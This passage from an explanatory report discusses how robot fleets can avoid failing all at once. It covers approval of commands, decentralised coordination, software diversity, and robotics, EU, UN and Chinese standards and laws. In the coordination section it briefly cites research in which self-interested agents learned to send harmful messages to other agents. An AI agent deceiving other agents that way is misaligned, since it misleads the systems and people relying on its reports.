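A delay gives people at each site time to refuse a command. Requiring two people to approve a command helps if both check it properly. If each person misses one bad command in ten, independently of the other, both miss only one in 100. If the second person approves whatever the first has signed, the rate stays at one in ten. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording what information each approver had, which at least lets investigators judge afterwards whether the approval was informed. For the riskiest changes, the second approval could require someone at each site to turn a key, which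 a distant intruder can't do.

An emergency recall can't wait an hour for approval, so one fixed command should be exempt. It should start the fallback that engineers have already stored on each robot, such as parking or putting down a load. The exemption should not cover every command that makes robots stop, because stopping is sometimes the more dangerous choice. The sender should not be able to choose a destination or change a setting.

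An intruder could still misuse the recall to halt the fleet. To reduce this risk, the system could let one supervisor recall a single cell immediately but require two people to recall all ten. In an emergency, ten supervisors could probably recall their own cells about as quickly. Restarting should get no exemption, because people may be reaching into the stopped robots.

### Coordination without a centre

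An operator can also let robots coordinate directly with each other. They can assign jobs by auction, with each robot bidding its travel time and the lowest bid winning. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) designed auctions in which the robots agree on the winners without an auctioneer, and proved that, under certain assumptions, the resulting assignment is worth at least half as much as the best possible one.

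Right of way is harder. In PIBT, the decentralised method from the earlier warehouse comparison, the robot with the highest priority claims the next point on its route. If another robot is standing there, it temporarily inherits that priority and has to move. If it can't, the first robot tries a different point. This prevents two robots from claiming the same point or swapping places. Okumura and colleagues, who designed PIBT, also proved that every robot eventually reaches its goal if every pair of neighbouring points on the map lies on a loop. A dead-end aisle breaks that condition, so two robots could block each other there indefinitely.

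This lowers throughput, as the earlier comparison showed. Simpler local rules can fail completely. For example, if four robots reach a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right, none of them ever moves.

It is less clear how much reliability a fleet gains in return. Nguyen and colleagues point out that studies of robot coordination typically assume reliable communication, so they provide little evidence about what happens when messages get lost, when a decentralised fleet should have its greatest advantage. A reasonable compromise is to use a central planner normally and local right-of-way rules when it fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends that robots keep avoiding collisions when other robots are silent or send conflicting messages. A robot should not wait for all the others to agree before it avoids an immediate collision.

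Even without a central controller, robots can pass faults to each other if they trust each other's messages. A robot with a dirty scanner might report a clear aisle as blocked and send all the others on a detour. The Unitree flaw could have let an infection spread by radio without a server. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research in which self-interested agents learned to send harmful messages to others.

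Robots can limit the effect of a false report by recording which robot sent each report and when, and by ignoring reports after a set time. How much proof a robot needs before acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. A robot should slow down at once if another reports a person in the aisle, but a second robot should confirm a blockage before the whole fleet changes route.

### The dispute over software diversity

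None of these divisions protects robots in different cells from a bug in the program they all run. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security experts, argued that if nearly all computers have the same flaws, one attack can disable nearly all of them. Its concern was Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on most of the world's computers. Windley (2003), in *The Cost of Principle*, quotes the report's central demand: "The goal must be to break the monoculture." A trade group that had criticised Microsoft before published the report. Geer later called diversity of platforms "the only answer" to such attacks.

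Critics of diversity objected first to its cost. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, argued that the savings from standard systems can outweigh the risks of a monoculture. The security specialist Marcus Ranum warned that administration costs "go off the chart" as systems become more varied. Another objection is that a mixture of systems contains more flaws in total. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, accepted that diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely, but pointed out that it also gives attackers more targets and adds points of failure.

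Both sides have a point. Suppose each version of the robots' software has a 10% chance per year of a failure that stops every robot running it. An operator can run one version on all 1,000 robots, or two versions with unrelated flaws on 500 robots each.

| | One version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 10% | 19% |
| Average number of robots stopped per year | 100 | 100 |
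| Chance that all 1,000 stop in the same year | 10% | 1% |

A hospital that can manage with half its carts but not without any should prefer two versions. However, if the flaw lets an intruder take over a robot, and one hijacked robot is enough to kill someone, a second version nearly doubles the danger. Two versions may also be worse than one if the maker has to split its engineers between them. If that raised each version's chance of failure to 15%, the average number of stopped robots would rise to 150 a year.

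Some diversity costs much less. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft was adding "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista, which varies where a program's parts are placed in memory, so an attack that relies on a fixed layout may fail. Geer felt vindicated but insisted the risks of the monoculture remained. Scrambling would not protect a fleet from an error in the program's logic, such as one that stops every robot on a certain date.

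In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the 2003 report, still considered diversity important, but thought it more important to protect the systems already in use. Those priorities are probably right for most robot fleets too, since repairing a missing permission check takes far less work than writing a second fleet manager.

### Do independent programs fail independently?

A second version helps only if it fails in different situations from the first. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on the same million test cases.

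The programs were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem.

The experiment is good evidence against assuming independence, but not against diversity. Its counts imply that when one program failed, any other given program failed on the same test about 2% of the time on average, while an identical copy would have failed every time. In the beta-factor model, this is a beta of about 2% for these errors, compared with 100% for copies.

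Robot software may do worse than this. Two versions can share an error in the specification, a faulty library or a type of sensor, and two learned models may have trained on much of the same data. But Leap-VLA and ABot-M0 had nearly opposite weaknesses in the simulated tests, so different models don't always fail in the same situations. A buyer can check for shared weaknesses by running both models on the same scenes. If each fails in 20% of scenes and both fail in 15%, far more than the 4% expected from independent failures, the second model adds little protection.

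An operator can get some of the benefit without paying for a second program by keeping two of its ten cells on the previous release. Those 200 robots would escape any fault the new release introduced, but they would still have all the older faults and would wait longer for ordinary repairs. Urgent security repairs should still go to them after a short trial.

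## What standards and laws require of a fleet

Hardly any standard or law requires an operator to divide its fleet into cells, so operators that do this usually do it by choice. Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. In the EU, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has listed for a particular law, its product is presumed to meet that law. Manufacturers there therefore have a strong reason to follow these standards even when they are voluntary.

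The table shows whether each standard or law covers one robot or a fleet, and whether it covers the central server, updates after sale, and many robots failing at once.

| Instrument | Robot or fleet | Central server | Updates after sale | Simultaneous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025), industrial robots | Robot, and the cell it works in | Only attacks that affect safety | No update process | No specific rule |
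| ISO 3691-4 (2023), driverless trucks | Truck and its control system | Yes, as part of that system | No update process | No specific rule |
| ISO 13482 (2014), personal care robots | Robot | No specific rule | No update process | No specific rule |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 (2020 and 2023), mobile robots | Robot, then the installed fleet | As part of the installation | As a change to the installation | Left to the risk assessment |
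| ISO 25785-1 (draft), balancing robots | Robot | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | Machine, or machines that work as one | As an outside influence on the machine | Yes, with a log of safety software | Only if it endangers people |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (in stages to 11 December 2027) | Product | Yes, including the maker's cloud | Yes, for security | Reports after serious attacks |
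| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | Vehicle type and maker's processes | Yes, against attacks | Through monitoring | Attacks that disable the server |
| UN Regulation 156, vehicle updates | Vehicle type and maker's processes | As part of the update process | Yes | No specific rule |
| China's GB 44721-2026 (from 1 July 2027) | Vehicle type and maker's processes | Loss of remote help, in the draft | Yes | Car by car |

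### Robot standards

ISO 10218 covers robot arms in factories. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and part 2 is for the company that installs it in a work area with guards and other machines. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect safety. If an intruder stopped 500 robot arms without endangering anyone, the standard would not cover the loss.

ISO 3691-4 is more relevant to warehouses. Its definition of a driverless truck system includes the control system, whether it is on the truck or separate, so the standard can cover a fleet manager. Its detailed requirements mostly concern the truck, such as its brakes, its speed and how reliably it detects people. An annex covers the floor and requires, for example, half a metre of clearance on each side of a truck's path. An inspector could therefore check every truck and aisle without finding out what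 happens when a server restarts 300 trucks at once.

The American standard R15.08 comes closest to covering a fleet. Part 1 (2020) is for makers of industrial mobile robots. Part 2 (2023) is for companies that install one robot or a fleet at a site, and requires them to assess the risks of the installation. The trade association A3 planned a third part for companies that use the robots. A thorough installer could include a server crash in the assessment, but the standard does not limit how many robots a crash may stop.

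Balancing robots need their own standard because existing standards largely assume that a robot without power is safe. ISO's draft 25785-1 covers industrial robots that must keep themselves upright, on legs or wheels. It deals only with the robot itself, so even a finished version would not specify how 50 humanoids controlled by one server should behave when they lose that server.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

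The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and is meant to address new risks, including those of autonomous mobile machines, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The EU first set it to apply from 14 January 2027 and later corrected the date to 20 January, according to a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Machines sold before that date follow the old directive, so for years many fleets will contain some robots built under the old rules and some built under the new ones.

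In January 2026, industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions to 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) cites a shortage of experts, fragmented standards and the cost of complying twice. IBF Solutions reports that prEN 50742, a planned European standard on protection against corruption, was running late.

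The EU does not appear to have agreed. It did amend the Machinery Regulation through a wider law on AI that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). But a Northern Ireland Assembly document about that amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the regulation's start date.

The EU has moved the start date of the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI built into products to 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU. EUROGIP notes that a camera system that detects people could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on standards developed for the AI Act, but they must still assess the risks themselves (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

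The most important clauses for a fleet are in Annex III, which lists the safety requirements. Under Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, connecting a machine to another device, including a remote one, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify and protect the software and data that safety depends on, and the machine must record any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not.

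Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. Neither operators nor a machine that learns may change the limits of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard. This rule is close to the second condition for a local veto, that the centre cannot loosen the limits. The section also requires a log of safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload.

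These clauses treat the server mainly as an outside influence that each robot must withstand. They also concern hazards, which the Regulation defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health. If a server crash brought 300 carriers to a safe stop, the carriers would normally comply, even if a hospital then ran out of medicines.

Sections 3.2.4 and 3.3 cover remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines. A supervisor may only stop a machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and may do so only while they can see its surroundings, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order, so the law requires something close to a local veto.

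Section 3.2.4 also requires that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. If 200 carriers depend on one supervisory server and it crashes, all 200 have to stop, on a strict reading. The clause protects people near each machine, but it also makes the server a single point of failure. A maker could reduce this risk by giving each cell its own supervisory server. The clause applies only "where relevant", and it is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret it.

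The requirement to see the surroundings could make restarts after a fleet-wide stop safer, because one person could not restart all 200 carriers with a click unless cameras covered the area around each one. But the clause concerns a human supervisor, so it probably does not prevent fleet management software from restarting the carriers automatically, which is more dangerous.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

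The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a device or network. It treats the maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs that service for one of its functions. A fleet manager sold separately counts as its own product. The Act therefore covers the central server more directly than any of the robot standards do.

The Act's reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. A maker that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. These duties also apply to products that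 the maker sold before the Act takes full effect.

A flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The researchers who demonstrated the flaws in DJI's vacuums and Yarbo's mowers were not malicious, so their demonstrations alone would probably not have triggered a report. A server crash caused by an ordinary bug would probably not count as exploitation either.

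From December 2027, makers also have to control access to their products, ship them with secure default settings and repair flaws without delay. Yarbo gave all its robots the same administrator password, which would almost certainly have broken these rules. Makers have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

The Act favours automatic security updates that users can postpone or turn off. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction exempts products whose users would not expect automatic updates, particularly in industrial settings where an update could disrupt operations. The Act does not require a staged rollout, but it seems to allow one if the maker can justify the delay for robots updated later.

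### Vehicles under UN and US rules

UN Regulations 155 and 156 require an authority to approve both the vehicle type and the maker's processes for security and updates. They apply in countries that have adopted them, including EU members, Britain and Japan, but not in the United States.

Regulation 155 lists threats that a maker has to consider, including several that involve the servers behind the vehicles. For example, an attacker could use a server to reach the vehicles, or stop a server from providing services they depend on. A robotaxi maker would therefore have to consider an attack that cuts off its whole fleet, but the regulation would not apply if a bug did the same thing.

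Regulation 156 requires a vehicle to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This rule would not have helped the Jeeps, because their update installed successfully. The regulation also requires the maker to check beforehand whether an update could affect other systems needed for safe driving. That check is aimed at faults like the one in the Jeeps. The regulation does not require the maker to update a few cars before the rest.

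The UN has two newer regulations for automated driving as a whole, Global Technical Regulation 26 and Regulation 185. In November 2026, China, the EU, the United States and four other countries proposed work on amendments to both, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Any rule on fleet-wide failure that came out of this work would still be years away.

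In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a defect. A recall covers every vehicle with the defect, so it can cover a whole fleet, but only after something has gone wrong. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA warned companies to improve how their vehicles respond in emergencies, but the letter does not have the force of a regulation (Campbell, 2026, in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, but does not require them to report a stoppage that blocks a city for hours without a crash.

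### China's standard for automated driving

China has gone furthest in regulating what a car does when remote help fails. GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, was issued on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves, either with a person ready to take over (Level 3) or without one (Level 4). Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it excludes automated parking.

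The approval draft, finished in June, required a car to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. The 凤凰网 commentary on the Wuhan stoppage argued that Baidu would have to prove its cars can do this. According to TechNode, the final text also covers remote assistance, but news reports on the final text do not repeat this clause, so the wording may have changed.

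The standard also addresses where a car should stop. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told Xinhua that a Level 4 car in trouble should aim to reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, and a Level 3 car should aim for the roadside. The cars that stopped in Wuhan's fast lanes missed that aim. But Sun described reaching such a place as the goal of the manoeuvre, so the standard may accept a stop in the lane if the car cannot go further.

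The maker's duties continue through over-the-air updates and after-sales service, according to the trade site CCTIME飞象网. The site also reads the standard as barring makers from using ordinary customers as test subjects. A maker could presumably still release a fully tested update in stages, but would find it harder to justify a trial like Tesla's, in which drivers tried out unfinished software.

Two other mandatory standards, GB 44495 on cybersecurity and GB 44496 on updates, have applied to new vehicle types since July 2026. A draft traffic law would let authorities suspend an automated driving system that poses a risk. They could then stop a dangerous fleet quickly, but the suspension would also take every car with the same system off the road at once.

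### Hospital and home robots

A robot's legal category depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on where it works. The table shows the usual position in the EU.

| Robot | Medical-device law | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital delivery cart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Room-disinfection robot | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Patient lift or surgical robot | Yes | Mainly through medical-device law | No |
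| Robot vacuum | No | No | Yes |
| Robot mower | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robotaxi | No | No | No, because vehicle rules apply |

A delivery cart carries medicines but does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is legally a machine, like a warehouse carrier. A disinfection robot is usually also a machine, unless its maker sells it for disinfecting medical devices. Classification under American law also depends on intended use. This is one reason the FDA's recall records include faults in surgical robots but are unlikely to include a stopped delivery cart, even if the stoppage delayed urgent medicine.

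The robot standards also fit the cart poorly. ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of public areas and refers to ISO 13482 for them, but the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was written for personal care robots, such as those that carry people or help them walk. A cart that shares a corridor with visitors needs parts of both standards. ISO has been working on a revision of ISO 13482 that would help by covering service robots more generally.

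The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances, including robot vacuums. EU rules for radio equipment cover these vacuums instead, and since August 2025 those rules have required protection of networks and personal data. Garden machines do not count as household appliances, so the Machinery Regulation will apply to new robot mowers. The division is reasonable, since a mower can do much more physical harm than a vacuum, but a humanoid robot sold for housework would be harder to classify.

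### Who answers for the whole fleet

A maker or test body assesses a robot's design against the standards, often using a few examples, rather than certifying each machine. Most robot makers are allowed to declare compliance themselves. The maker then sells thousands of copies of the design, so any fault the assessment misses is in every copy.

The Machinery Regulation addresses injuries from machines, not the loss of a service, and ISO 25785-1 addresses the individual robot. The clearest gap is in ISO 7856, which ISO (2025) published for remote support of slow automated vehicles on fixed routes. It covers monitoring, assistance and limited remote driving, but not strategic functions or daily start-up and shutdown, according to BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*. Strategic functions normally include deciding where vehicles go, so the standard leaves out much of what a fleet manager does,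 as well as starting a whole fleet at once.

Some standards and laws cover more than the individual robot. R15.08 requires an assessment of the installed fleet, Regulation 155 covers attacks on servers, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the maker's cloud. IEC 62443, the source of zones and conduits, applies to whole control systems.

The Machinery Regulation could also apply to a fleet as a whole, because it counts several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole". Whoever puts them together must then assess the risks of the whole group. Under section 1.2.4.4, where machines work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Carriers that share a fleet manager and give way to one another arguably function as an integral whole. But the Commission's guidance on the old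 directive excludes machines that are connected but work independently, and a maker could argue that each carrier does its own job.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that components that have each passed verification may still fail as a system because their assumptions conflict. For example, a robot's restart function may rely on a person having checked the area, while the server relies on the robot having checked it. Each could pass its own test, and the robot could still start with someone's arm inside it.

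The claim is therefore right about the outcome but oversimplifies the law. Existing rules cover many causes of a fleet-wide failure, especially attacks, but none of the rules in the table limits the share of a fleet that one fault may stop or how long an operator may take to recover it.

Some local rules come closer. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Even with approval, a company with 100 cars would need at least 34 officers, compared with three at Waymo's ratio of one to 43. If all 100 cars stopped at once, staff would have to be sent to every car within 15 minutes. Few companies could do that, so the rule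 gives them a strong reason to ensure their cars can recover by themselves.

California's AB 1777, due to apply from July 2026, gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after emergency officials send a message. An inspector could test both this limit and Shanghai's in a drill, which makes them more useful than a general duty to be prepared. However, a car that has lost its connection to the server could not receive the order to leave.

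Better training for remote staff would solve only part of the problem. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on training and assessing them. Good training might have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, but it would have done little about the queue of requests in San Francisco.

Some operators have legal duties of their own. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for important services, requires most larger hospitals to have backups and plans for keeping services running. A hospital that depends on delivery carts should include them in those plans. A warehouse operator not covered by the directive can write the missing requirements, such as a maximum recovery time and a test with the server disconnected, into its purchase contract.

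The owner of a home robot usually has one vacuum or mower and cannot test or divide the fleet it belongs to. Only the maker can do that. The Cyber Resilience Act gives the maker security duties, but if an ordinary server fault stopped every vacuum it had sold, the owners would mostly have to make individual claims under consumer law.
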